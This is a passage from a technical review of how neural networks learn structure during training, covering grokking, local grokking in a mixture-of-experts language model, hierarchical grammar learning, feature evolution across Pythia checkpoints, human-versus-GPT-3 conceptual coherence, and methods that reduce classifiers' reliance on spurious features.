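Here n is the number of direct examples, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples of two related constructions, and r₁ and r₂ measure how much one example of each helps. This formula is only a sketch, but it shows what researchers would need to measure. When a model is learning "a beautiful five days", r would be well above zero for "a few plums" and close to zero for "the usual forty dollars fine", so we can't estimate r from how similar two phrases look. It would be close to zero for all the indirect evidence that Oba and colleagues tested with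 made-up words.

The formula also treats examples as interchangeable, although the models learned more from varied examples of the construction than from repetitive ones. It leaves out competition between features, too. Once a network relies on fur, for instance, it learns little about shape from furry cats because of gradient starvation. How much a network learns from an example therefore depends on what it has already learned.

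## Do large networks reorganise their representations during training?

Some small transformers replace one way of solving a task with another during training, but the evidence for large language models is weaker. Researchers have seen features in these models appear, fade and change direction, and outputs come to depend on different features as training went on. Rogers and McClelland found more extensive reorganisation in their small network, which broke up its colour groups and formed groups of plants and animals.

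### What would count as reorganisation

A network reorganises its representations if it first represents the canary as closest to the daisy and later as closest to the robin, because an old grouping has broken up and a new one has formed. If the canary and the robin start out together and later move apart, the network has only added detail to an existing group. The network can reorganise without forgetting that canaries are yellow. In the linear theory, for example, the coherent mode only has to outgrow the colour mode.

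The new grouping also has to affect the network's output. Researchers could test this by changing the part of the canary's representation that places it among the birds and checking whether the network still predicts that the canary has wings. If it does, the grouping may be a by-product that the network doesn't use.

Test accuracy can rise late in training without any reorganisation, because the last layer may start giving more weight to a feature that the network already represents. Kirichenko and colleagues produced a similar rise by retraining only the last layer. Activity patterns can also change without changing which items are similar. For example, if all the patterns rotate together, the distances between them stay the same.

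### How a network stops memorising sums

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks such as modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). They trained each network on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. In some runs, the network learned the training sums while still performing at chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to 100%. They called this "grokking", and found that networks with fewer training examples needed more training to generalise.

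Studies have found grokking in networks other than transformers, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025). Some researchers had earlier suspected that it was unique to transformers.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how the trained networks add. Let p be the number of hours on the clock, and let w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding b rotates that point further around the circle, which the network can compute with a standard identity:

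cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, the correct answer is 2, so a + b − c is 12, which is one full turn when k = 1. The network combines the scores from several values of k to widen the gap between the correct answer and the others.

Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network first memorises the training sums, then gradually develops the rotation mechanism, and finally removes the components that did the memorising. Test accuracy jumps late, after the mechanism behind it has been developing for some time. The researchers had to understand how the finished network worked before they could measure this hidden progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually analyse the finished mechanism first,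 then look for it at earlier checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training).

This case meets much of the standard for reorganisation. A network that has memorised its sums doesn't have to represent 3 and 4 in any particular relation to each other, whereas the rotation method places every number on a circle and uses those positions to compute the answers. But the network didn't start by grouping numbers by a shared surface feature, so the change is unlike the canary's move from the yellow things to the birds.

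### Why the general solution wins

The network has already learned the training sums when it drops the memorised solution, so training error alone can't easily explain the change. Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights. The network then minimises

training error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

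where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two solutions both get the training sums right, the penalty favours the one that needs smaller weights to do so. Varma and colleagues call that solution more efficient.

A memorising solution has to store every training sum, so it needs more resources as the training set grows. The rotation method is a general solution and needs the same amount however many sums there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising takes one unit per sum and the rotation method takes 1,000 units. The critical dataset size would then be 1,000 sums, where the two are equal. With 3,000 sums the rotation method takes fewer units, and with 500 memorising does. Networks memorise first because they can learn that solution faster.

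This account predicts that a network that has grokked will go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues found this "ungrokking" on many modular arithmetic tasks, with test accuracy often falling to nearly 0%. The account also predicts that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size, where neither solution has much advantage, will generalise only partly. The researchers confirmed this too, and call it "semi-grokking".

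The amount of data a network needed also depended on its training history. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached about 70% test accuracy. Networks that had already grokked fell to that level only when their dataset was cut to 800–1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues suggest that training can first find an inefficient version of the general solution and later improve it, which might explain why a new network needs more data.

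Other evidence also points to the size of the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Liu and colleagues, who could produce or prevent grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights.

### Is this the same mechanism as coherent covariation?

Grokking and coherent covariation both favour structure that helps with many cases. The weights that place numbers on a circle are useful for every sum, so errors on different sums can strengthen them together, whereas errors on other sums don't strengthen the weights that store the answer to 9 + 5. Errors on wings, feathers and flight regrouped the birds in a similar way, because they all moved the network's representation of the canary towards that of the robin.

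Grokking differs from Rogers and McClelland's simulation in what causes the change, though. Their network was still making errors on wings and feathers after it had learned the colours. A grokking network has very little training error left, so the weight penalty causes more of the change. Modular addition also has no frequent surface feature that competes with a rarer property. Finally, the grokking network removes its old solution, while in the linear theory the colour mode keeps its full strength.

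We therefore shouldn't expect longer training to remove a shortcut the way it can remove memorisation. Memorising a thousand cat photographs requires the network to store something about each one, so a weight penalty discourages it. Recognising fur takes one feature that works for nearly all of them and may need smaller weights than recognising shape, in which case the penalty could help preserve the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks also kept some of the shortcut after learning the core rule.

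Grokking may still be connected to the learning that the linear theory describes. Yunis links grokking to falling rank in the network's weights, meaning that the weights use fewer independent directions. The linear theory also describes a network whose knowledge lies in a few strong directions. But weight decay can produce this pattern even when the data has no covarying properties, so the similarity doesn't establish a common cause.

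### Does grokking happen in language-model pretraining?

Language models usually read most of their training text only once, whereas the networks in the addition experiments saw the same examples thousands of times. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training for much longer on the same data might move a language model from memorising to understanding. This could help as developers run out of good new text, but the suggestion extrapolates from small artificial tasks.

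Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the effect in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its training and counted a text as memorised once the model's error on it became low and stayed low. They also briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

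Benchmark scores started to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a certain amount of related text, and this amount was larger for mathematics and programming than for the other subjects. The researchers matched groups of training texts with similar test questions. Within each matched pair, accuracy on the questions rose after the error on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model had memorised later. They call this "local grokking", because different parts of the data go through it at different times.

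Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's error can level off on texts it hasn't yet read, so low error may be a sign of generalisation rather than memorisation. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to consistently answer them correctly. A group chosen this way will tend to show a sudden rise in accuracy, whatever happened inside the model. The delays are more informative than the sudden rises, but they depend on how well the texts and questions were matched.

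The study also examined which parts of the model processed each input. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each input to only a few of them. Li and colleagues listed the experts that contributed most for each input, and counted the changes needed to turn one input's list into another's. At first, most inputs used nearly the same experts. The lists diverged while the model was memorising, and became more similar again after the error had levelled off.

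The return to shared experts was largest in early layers, while the lists in the final layer continued to diverge. In all four subjects, benchmark scores were higher when the lists were more similar, and the correlation between scores and the distance between lists ranged from −0.93 to −0.98. However, these correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate strongly.

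This finding is more relevant to reorganisation than the benchmark scores, because it concerns which inputs the model processes in similar ways. But a fall in the average distance could mean that the model came to process all inputs more similarly, rather than that the inputs formed new groups. Sending an input through different experts could show whether the answers depend on the shared experts.

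### From word order to sentence structure

Small transformers trained on grammar are a clearer case of a network moving from a surface feature to a deeper one. To turn "the bird that can't sing can fly" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule is to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which gives the ungrammatical "can't the bird that sing can fly?" The simpler rule is linear, meaning that it uses only word order, and the correct rule is hierarchical, meaning that it uses how phrases nest inside one another.

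Researchers can train a network only on questions for which the linear and hierarchical rules give the same answer, then test it on sentences where the answers differ. Several such studies concluded that transformers tend to learn the linear rule. But Murty and colleagues found that some transformers switched to the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had mastered ordinary test sentences, a change which the researchers called structural grokking. Unlike a network that has memorised its sums, a network that has learned the linear rule already generalises to new sentences of the familiar kind, and fails only when the two rules give different answers.

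Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied what the training data contributes. For each dataset they trained 50 transformers that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random details of training. The networks had to form questions and copy ordinary statements. The copying task included no questions, so it gave no direct evidence about which verb to move to form a question.

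The copied statements nevertheless determined which rule the networks learned. When every copied statement had a clause in the middle of the main sentence, as in "the dog that chased the cats barks", the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule for questions. When every extra clause came at the end, as in "the dog chased the cats that bark", none of the 50 networks learned that rule, although all of them scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

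Qin and colleagues explain this by what a network needs to predict the next word. In the first sentence, "barks" agrees with "dog", although "cats" is closer. The number of words between a subject and its verb varies, so tracking sentence structure is more efficient than learning every possible word sequence. In the second sentence, nearby words are enough. Once a network tracks structure for statements, it can use the same structure for questions.

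This fits the idea of coherent covariation, because one structure helps with many predictions. It also resembles the way phrases like "a few days" helped models learn "a beautiful five days". Qin and colleagues cite Ahuja and colleagues, who found that only networks trained to predict every next word generalised hierarchically. This again suggests that having many targets matters.

In a second task, networks had to change a sentence from the past to the present tense. For "the dog near the cats barked", the linear rule uses the nearest noun and gives "bark" instead of "barks". When only 5% of the training sentences had a clause in the middle, most networks did worse than chance on sentences like this one. At 50%, most networks learned the hierarchical rule.

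### Why identical training can give opposite rules

With mixed training data, networks that differed only in their random seeds could end up with opposite rules. On sentences where the rules gave different answers, some networks were 100% accurate, some scored 0%, and others kept moving between the two. Their accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed perfect throughout, so monitoring only that score would not have shown these differences.

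Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving each network every 2,000 steps and averaging how much its accuracy on the disputed sentences changed between saves. In the question task, every stable network trained on these mixtures settled completely on one rule. When about a tenth of the statements favoured the linear rule, some stable networks settled on each rule.

Variety in sentence structure also mattered. The researchers kept the number of statements at 50,000, all with clauses in the middle, and varied how many sentence structures they contained.

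| Different structures in the statements | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the network uses the hierarchical rule only for familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, and the network uses the hierarchical rule generally |

The same three stages appeared when 99% of the statements favoured the linear rule, except that the networks trained on varied data settled on that rule instead. Varied data therefore makes networks more likely to learn a general rule, but doesn't determine which one.

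These networks do change what their output depends on, but it is less clear that their representations reorganise. Ahuja and colleagues showed that the two rules can coexist in a network, so a network that repeatedly switches between them has probably kept both and changed how much weight it gives each. Qin and colleagues concluded that delayed hierarchical generalisation results from competition between parts of the data that favour different rules. Without that competition, their networks learned one rule directly, with no gradual transition. They caution that results from their artificial grammar, which has only 72 words, may not hold for larger models.

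### What appears and what fades in a language model

To follow features through a real language model's training, researchers need to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this with a crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder described earlier. It approximates the model's activity for an input x at checkpoint t as

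f₁(x)·d₁(t) + f₂(x)·d₂(t) + …

Here f₁(x) is how active the first feature is for input x, and d₁(t) is the direction that represents the feature at checkpoint t. The length of d₁(t) shows how strongly the model represents the feature at that checkpoint.

Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and concentrated on a middle layer of each. Some features were present in the random network before training. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the smaller model, features usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints once they had formed.

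More complex features tended to appear later. Features that respond to the preceding word mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared after step 10,000. But when Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the time at which each feature was strongest.

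Most features' directions also changed around step 1,000, becoming almost perpendicular to what they had been, and rotated much more slowly after that. This may not be reorganisation, because the directions could have all rotated together, in which case the model would still have represented the same inputs as similar. To find out, we would need to compare the distances between the representations of different inputs before and after step 1,000.

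The crosscoder can't easily show a single feature changing what it responds to, because f₁(x) is the same at every checkpoint. If a feature that responded to yellow things gradually came to respond to birds, the crosscoder would probably represent the change as one feature fading while another appeared. Finding out whether the new feature had developed from the old one would take further work.

The strongest evidence that the model's output came to depend on different features comes from subject–verb agreement. In a phrase such as "the teachers near the desk", the model must choose "are", although "desk" is singular. Features for plural nouns appeared first. Later, the model developed features for phrases like "near the desk" and for the point where such a phrase ends, and three of these in turn contributed the most to its choice. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance,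 and keeping only a few dozen restored it. The later features seem to have refined the model's method without breaking up its grouping of plural nouns.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints from after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. They measured what share of a feature's total effect on a task occurred at each checkpoint. A feature that detected the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 33% at the second and 15% at the last. The model came to depend less on that feature but did not lose it.

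### Old information can remain after the output changes

Early in training, language models mostly learn how often each word occurs, then which words tend to follow each other. Ge and colleagues found that the models' predictions came close to these simple frequencies before most features had formed. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the predictions of Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters were closest to plain word frequencies at steps 256 and 128 respectively, then moved away from them. But probes could still read word frequency from the models' representations long afterwards.

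The models had therefore stopped predicting from word frequency alone but still retained the frequency information. A probe could still detect an old feature after a network had reorganised its representations, just as a network that groups the canary with the robin can still represent the canary as yellow.

The study also measured which features training was acting on at each checkpoint. The researchers used a probe to find the directions that carried a concept, such as part of speech, then compared the share of the squared error gradient in those directions with the share expected by chance. In a 1,024-dimensional representation, for instance, 15 random directions would contain about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the concept's directions contained 6%, the score would be 2, because 6% is two doublings of 1.5%. The researchers then subtracted the score for a probe trained on random labels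 to get a measure they call Concept Energy.

Concept Energy peaked before the concept's decodability rose fastest for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger. About 45% of the individual layers had more than one peak, so training could return to a concept long after probes could decode it. But the order depended on how the researchers defined the key moment. The point at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the fastest rise in decodability for only four of the 12 concepts in each model.

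Behaviour changed later still in the one grammatical case tested. In the smaller model, a probe's ability to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, but the model's own verb predictions improved fastest around step 1,400. A researcher who watched only the model's predictions might have thought it had just learned grammatical number. But Concept Energy doesn't measure whether the model relies on a concept, so it can't confirm reorganisation without an intervention.

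### Do language models end up with concepts like people's?

Even if we don't know how a language model's concepts changed during training, we can test whether the trained model groups things as people do. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared people with GPT-3 and two smaller FLAN models. Timothy Rogers, who developed the theory of coherent covariation with McClelland, was a co-author.

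The researchers used 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians, and measured their similarity in three ways. One task was to list each item's features and check which of them applied to the other items. Another was to choose which of two items was more like a third, and the last was to rate the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. For each task, the researchers arranged the 30 items in a three-dimensional space, then calculated how much of the variation in distances in one space could be explained by the distances in another.

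People's answers were very consistent across tasks, although the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States. Feature lists and three-way choices shared 96% of their variation, feature lists and ratings shared 84%, and choices and ratings shared 72%.

The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers GPT-3's answers could explain.

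| GPT-3's task | People's feature lists | People's three-way choices | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Three-way choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's answers were close to people's when it listed features, but much less so when it rated pairs. Its ratings explained less than half of the variation in its answers to the other tasks. Suresh and colleagues concluded that language models lack the stable conceptual structure found in people.

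Most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from the ratings. Its feature lists and three-way choices shared 72% of their variation, the same as the lowest figure for people. GPT-3 may have been poor at using a seven-point scale, in which case its ratings would be weak evidence of how it represented snakes and hammers. Asking some models to reason step by step made their answers more like people's, but it made only some of them more consistent across tasks, and none as consistent as people.

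Suresh and colleagues suggest a deeper reason for the difference. Theories of human memory often propose a core of conceptual knowledge that stays much the same across tasks. Rumelhart's network has such a core by design, since its pattern for the canary doesn't depend on the question. A transformer's representation of a word depends on the surrounding text, so a new question can change which items it represents similarly. Researchers therefore have to test a language model in several contexts to find out whether it has regrouped the canary.

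These results shouldn't be applied to current models, which have far more training than GPT-3 and often learn from images as well as text. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the lack of sensory experience could help explain why the models' concepts were less coherent. They also tested only finished models. Giving the same three tasks to successive checkpoints of one model would show whether its groupings changed during training and, if so, in which tasks.

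## What makes a network rely less on surface features?

The most dependable way to make a network rely less on a surface feature is to train it more on examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. Researchers have also changed how fast a network learns different features, stopped it from reusing directions it has already learned, and trained it to predict more than one label. The evidence for these methods is weaker, and some can make the network rely more on the surface feature if the core feature is learned first.

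### Showing the minority group more often

In the earlier example of 1,000 cat photographs, once the network relies on fur, the ten hairless cats push it towards shape with a total weight of only about 9.9. If each of them is counted 50 times, the total rises to nearly 500, which is about as strong as the push towards shape at the start of training.

Balancing the groups also removes the shortcut's head start, however strong the shortcut is. Fazla and Hashemi's condition for a head start is β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, and 2α − 1 is zero when the two groups are the same size.

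Training on balanced groups requires a group label for every training example, which is expensive to collect. Giving a few examples extra weight also means that memorising them reduces the training loss more. Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that group DRO, which concentrates on the worst-performing group, can overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation.

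### Finding the minority group from early mistakes

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should mostly be on the minority group. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) gives an example with coloured digits, where the network's output depended almost entirely on colour for the first two passes through the data.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) turned this into a simple method. They trained a network normally for a limited time and listed the training examples it got wrong. They then trained a second network from scratch, repeating each listed example many times. The table shows the results in percent.

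| Benchmark | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Average, ordinary training | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 95.6 | 88.0 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 82.4 | 78.6 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 92.6 | 91.1 |

On average, the method achieved three-quarters of the improvement that group DRO achieved with full group labels, at some cost in average accuracy.

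The list of mistakes included many images from outside the minority. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images and 19.1% of the list. The list also contained a disproportionate number of waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds of any kind were uncommon in the training set. These images were useful, since removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. But when the researchers replaced every listed image with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed, at 86%. This is good evidence that the method works by changing how often the network sees each group, and that the particular images matter little.

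Liu and colleagues still needed some group labels to choose settings such as the length of the first training run. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when that run lasted 40 to 60 epochs. If the run is too short, the mistakes are only weakly related to the shortcut, and if it is too long, the network also fits the minority and the list of mistakes shrinks. When the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both worse than ordinary training in the table. A small labelled set was enough to avoid this. With 119 labelled Waterbirds images, the method reached 86.9%, but with half as many it reached only 76.0%.

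Fazla and Hashemi (2026) use two networks to decide which examples to keep. Training the first network gives more weight to the examples with the lowest error, which strengthens that network's reliance on the shortcut. The second network trains with the first one's answers added to its own, so it gains little from learning the shortcut again. Each example then has two scores, one for how badly the shortcut fits it and one for how hard its core feature is to learn. They first pick examples that the shortcut fits badly, then fill the remaining places with majority examples chosen by the second score.

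An ordinary network trained on the selected 10% of Waterbirds reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.2% for one trained on all the images and 62.2% for one trained on a random 10%. A random 10% balanced using the true group labels gave 92.7%, so on this benchmark the selection scores mainly substituted for the labels. They may help more when the minority is tiny. On a set of coloured digits where only 0.5% of the examples lacked their class's usual colour, the selected examples gave 83.4% and the balanced random ones 71.7%, although the second figure varied a lot between runs.

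### What happens when the core feature is easier?

These methods find the minority group only if the network learns the shortcut first. In Fazla and Hashemi's simplified model, the average margin (how confidently the network gives the right answer) starts at zero and initially changes at these rates:

majority: (β_c + β_s(2α − 1)) / 2

minority: (β_c − β_s(2α − 1)) / 2

Suppose 95% of the examples are in the majority and the shortcut has a strength of 1. If the core feature has a strength of 0.6, the rates are 0.75 for the majority and −0.15 for the minority, so the network starts by getting the minority wrong. If the core feature has a strength of 1.2, the rates are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the right answer for both groups from the beginning, and its mistakes no longer show which examples are in the minority.

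Even if the core feature were easy to learn, a real network would make some early mistakes, but many of them would probably be on blurred or mislabeled images. Repeating those examples would do little to reduce reliance on the shortcut and could teach the network errors.

*Complexity Matters* tested what happens between these two cases. Just Train Twice and a similar method found the minority when the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature. When the two were closer in complexity, the network learned them side by side, and the examples the methods picked out overlapped poorly with the true minority. Of all the examples in the two sets combined, fewer than half were ever in both, and repeating the chosen examples didn't improve worst-group accuracy. The methods also failed on a set of two-part images with harder features. *Complexity Matters* argues that the standard benchmarks have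 unusually simple shortcuts, so success on them may be weak evidence of success on harder cases.

A network may still need help in those cases, because even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning of that feature. Some newer methods still make this assumption too. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses the network's representations instead of its mistakes to find groups. If most circles in the training set are red and most stars are purple, the method relies on a purple circle having a representation closer to the average star's than to the average circle's. This happens only if colour influences the representation more than shape does.

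When the core feature might be easier to learn than the surface feature, it is safer to label a few hundred examples by group and use them for balancing or for retraining the last layer, because group labels don't depend on which feature the network learns first.

### Changing which features grow fastest

Optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, differ in how much they favour strong features. Suppose the gradient is 10 in the direction of one feature and 1 in the direction of another. Plain gradient descent moves ten times as far in the first direction, while Adam moves about equally far in both. Adam helped language models learn rare words.

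Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied how the choice of optimizer affects simplicity bias. Their artificial data had one cluster for one class and two for the other, so the best boundary between the classes was bent. They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent makes all the hidden units respond to one coordinate and produces a straight boundary, while a simplified version of Adam makes some units respond to both coordinates and produces a bent one.

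The researchers then trained small networks on handwritten digits with a coloured patch in the corner of each image, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. When they swapped the colours at test time, a network trained with SGD (gradient descent on small random batches) was right 66.6% of the time, and one trained with Adam 86% of the time.

Adam did more to improve the network's representations than to reduce its reliance on surface features. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph determined the label, and the digit agreed with it in 95% of the training examples. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks mostly followed the digit. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam.

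Muon, a newer optimiser, goes further than Adam by splitting the update for a whole weight matrix into modes and giving them all the same size. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon*, gradient descent in a two-layer linear network learns a mode with singular value s in a time proportional to 1/s, while an idealised Muon takes a time proportional to √s. A mode four times as strong as another therefore takes a quarter as long to learn with gradient descent, but twice as long with Muon.

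This would change the earlier example, in which a network grouped items first by colour and then by nine coherent properties. The coherent mode had a singular value of 8.49, against 2.83 for colour, and gradient descent learned colour first only because colour appeared four times as often in training. If Muon worked from averages over all the training data, this difference in frequency wouldn't affect how fast it learned each mode. Both modes would grow together until colour reached its limit of 2.83, and the coherent mode would then keep growing alone. The network would therefore skip the stage at which colour dominates.

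### Why the results on optimisers differ

*To Use or not to Use Muon* found that SGD could rely less on a shortcut than Muon or Adam, which seems to contradict Vasudeva and colleagues. Each handwritten digit had one lit pixel whose position also revealed the label. The researchers tested the networks on digits without the pixel and recorded each network's best accuracy during training. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright.

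The difference between the results can be explained by which feature was stronger, since SGD learns the stronger feature first. With a faint pixel, the digit's shape was stronger, so SGD's bias helped, and an optimiser that learned both features at once picked up the pixel sooner. With a bright pixel, SGD learned the pixel shortcut first, and learning both features at once was an improvement. Vasudeva and colleagues mostly used shortcuts that were much simpler than the core feature, as in the bright-pixel case. They also say that richer features aren't always desirable.

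SGD's advantage with the faint pixel depends on stopping at the right time, because the comparison used peak accuracy. Someone without pixel-free images wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked.

Learning features at equal speed doesn't guarantee that a network learns the core feature, either. Yunis trained networks on images that combined a digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. Networks trained with Muon still ignored the photographs, possibly because Muon equalises directions that are already in the gradient, and a network has to build up a feature like "truck" over several layers before that feature has a clear direction to equalise.

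Equal learning speed can also make a network less likely to find a shared representation. In another experiment, *To Use or not to Use Muon* gave a linear network seven input sources and seven output sources that all encoded the same simple task, and trained it on only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, the network found a common representation and got the untrained pairings right. With a simplified Muon, it also learned the trained pairings perfectly but failed on the others, because it had memorised each pairing separately. Coherent covariation depends on this kind of sharing, so an optimiser that helps a network learn rare properties could make it less likely to connect them.

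### Taking larger steps

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate, which scales each training step without changing its direction. Across artificial and natural image datasets, networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on shortcuts and made more use of core features. They also lost less accuracy when the researchers removed some of the networks' units.

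The linear theory can't explain this result. It assumes small steps, and under that assumption a larger learning rate speeds up every mode by the same factor, so the network still learns the same feature first. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes on the minority group, which large steps make more common.

The cross-entropy formula suggests why such mistakes could help. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training examples contradict the shortcut, and that the network has a margin of m on the majority and −m on the minority. The minority supplies about 23% of the total gradient weight when m is 1 and about 94% when m is 5, because by then the network has almost nothing left to learn from the majority. The total weight is only about a third as large when m is 5, but a larger learning rate can make up for that.

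If this explanation is right, a large learning rate won't help when the training set has no counterexamples, since the network then has no confident mistakes to correct. It would also work differently from Adam or Muon, which change how quickly the network learns some features relative to others. The finding is compatible with the work on optimisers but complicates comparisons between them. If step size affects reliance on shortcuts, a difference between Adam and SGD could partly reflect the learning rate chosen for each.

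### Blocking what the network has already learned

Balancing and large steps both need examples where the shortcut fails. Yunis tried to make networks learn a second feature without such examples. In his images, a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Ordinary networks used only the digits, which left almost no error to drive learning about the vehicles.

Yunis trained a four-layer network until it had converged and took the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix. He assumed that these carried the features the network had learned. He then trained a new network from scratch and removed those directions from its weights and from every update. If V is a matrix whose columns are the blocked directions, the gradient G for a weight matrix becomes

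G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. For example, if the blocked direction is (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The new network can't reduce its error in the old way, so the error remains available for learning something else. After each round, Yunis added that network's strongest directions to the blocked list and started again.

He tested which half of the image each network relied on by replacing one half with an example from the other class and keeping the label the same. In early rounds, swapping the digits made the network wrong nearly every time, while swapping the vehicles made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on at least 60% of the images. The later networks were also less accurate on ordinary test images, because vehicles are harder to recognise than digits.

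The method didn't carry over to larger image classifiers. Yunis combined the representations of several networks and tested how well a linear layer could use them for a related task. The combined representations scored 30.4% when the networks came from successive rounds of blocking and 29.8% when they differed only in their random starting weights. He suggests that a large network can represent the same information in a direction at right angles to the blocked one, so blocking a direction doesn't necessarily block the feature.

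Blocking also removes whatever the network learned first, whether or not it is a shortcut. If the network had learned the vehicles first, the same procedure would have pushed it towards the digits. The method can produce networks that use different features, but choosing between them still requires other evidence.

### Giving the core feature more to predict

A network with several targets can keep learning after its error on one of them has become small. This may partly explain why the generative classifiers described earlier did better than standard ones, although their architectures also differed.

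The linear theory suggests that only some extra targets will help. Suppose the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training photographs, which gives them a correlation of 0.9. If every waterbird has webbed feet and no landbird does, webbed feet also have a correlation of 0.9 with the background. Adding "has webbed feet" as a target then strengthens the network's tendency to learn the background as much as its tendency to learn the bird. The two targets are perfectly coherent, but the network can predict both from the background.

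A property that varies among waterbirds and among landbirds would be a more useful training target. If long bills are equally common in both groups, the background doesn't help predict bill length, and the network has to use features of the bird itself. This could be why detailed labels help, since the water around a duck or a gull doesn't distinguish one from the other. Coherence still matters because several properties that depend on the bird's species can strengthen the same representation of it. The most useful targets would therefore vary together in ways that the surface feature can't predict.

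Explanations can influence which features a network relies on. In *Tell me why!*, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to predict explanations in words while they learned a task from rewards. In one experiment, several features identified the right object equally well during training, so the rewards didn't indicate which feature to use. The agents' later choices depended on which feature the explanations had mentioned. If most waterbirds in a dataset appear against water, an explanation that is identical for every waterbird would be less likely to have this effect, because a network could predict it from the background.

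The experiment shows that an extra target can determine which of several equally predictive features an agent uses. However, whoever wrote the explanations already knew which feature to mention, just as someone who labels groups knows which feature is the shortcut. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that coherence among targets would lead a network to the core feature without such guidance. The comparison above between useful and useless targets is only a prediction, which researchers could test on Waterbirds by adding the same number of targets in each case and changing only whether the background predicts them.

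## Is learning from coherent covariation the same as learning causes?

Learning which properties go together is not the same as learning causes, because different causes can produce the same covariation. A learner that knows only the covariation can predict what it will observe next, but may be wrong about what will happen if someone intervenes. In practice the two are harder to separate, because people and networks often learn from data in which someone has already intervened.

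Rogers and McClelland developed their account partly as an answer to theory-theory, the view that implicit causal theories hold concepts together. In their summary of this view, people's beliefs about what causes an object's properties determine which things they treat as similar, which properties matter for category membership, and which are easy to learn.

### Why similarity seemed too weak

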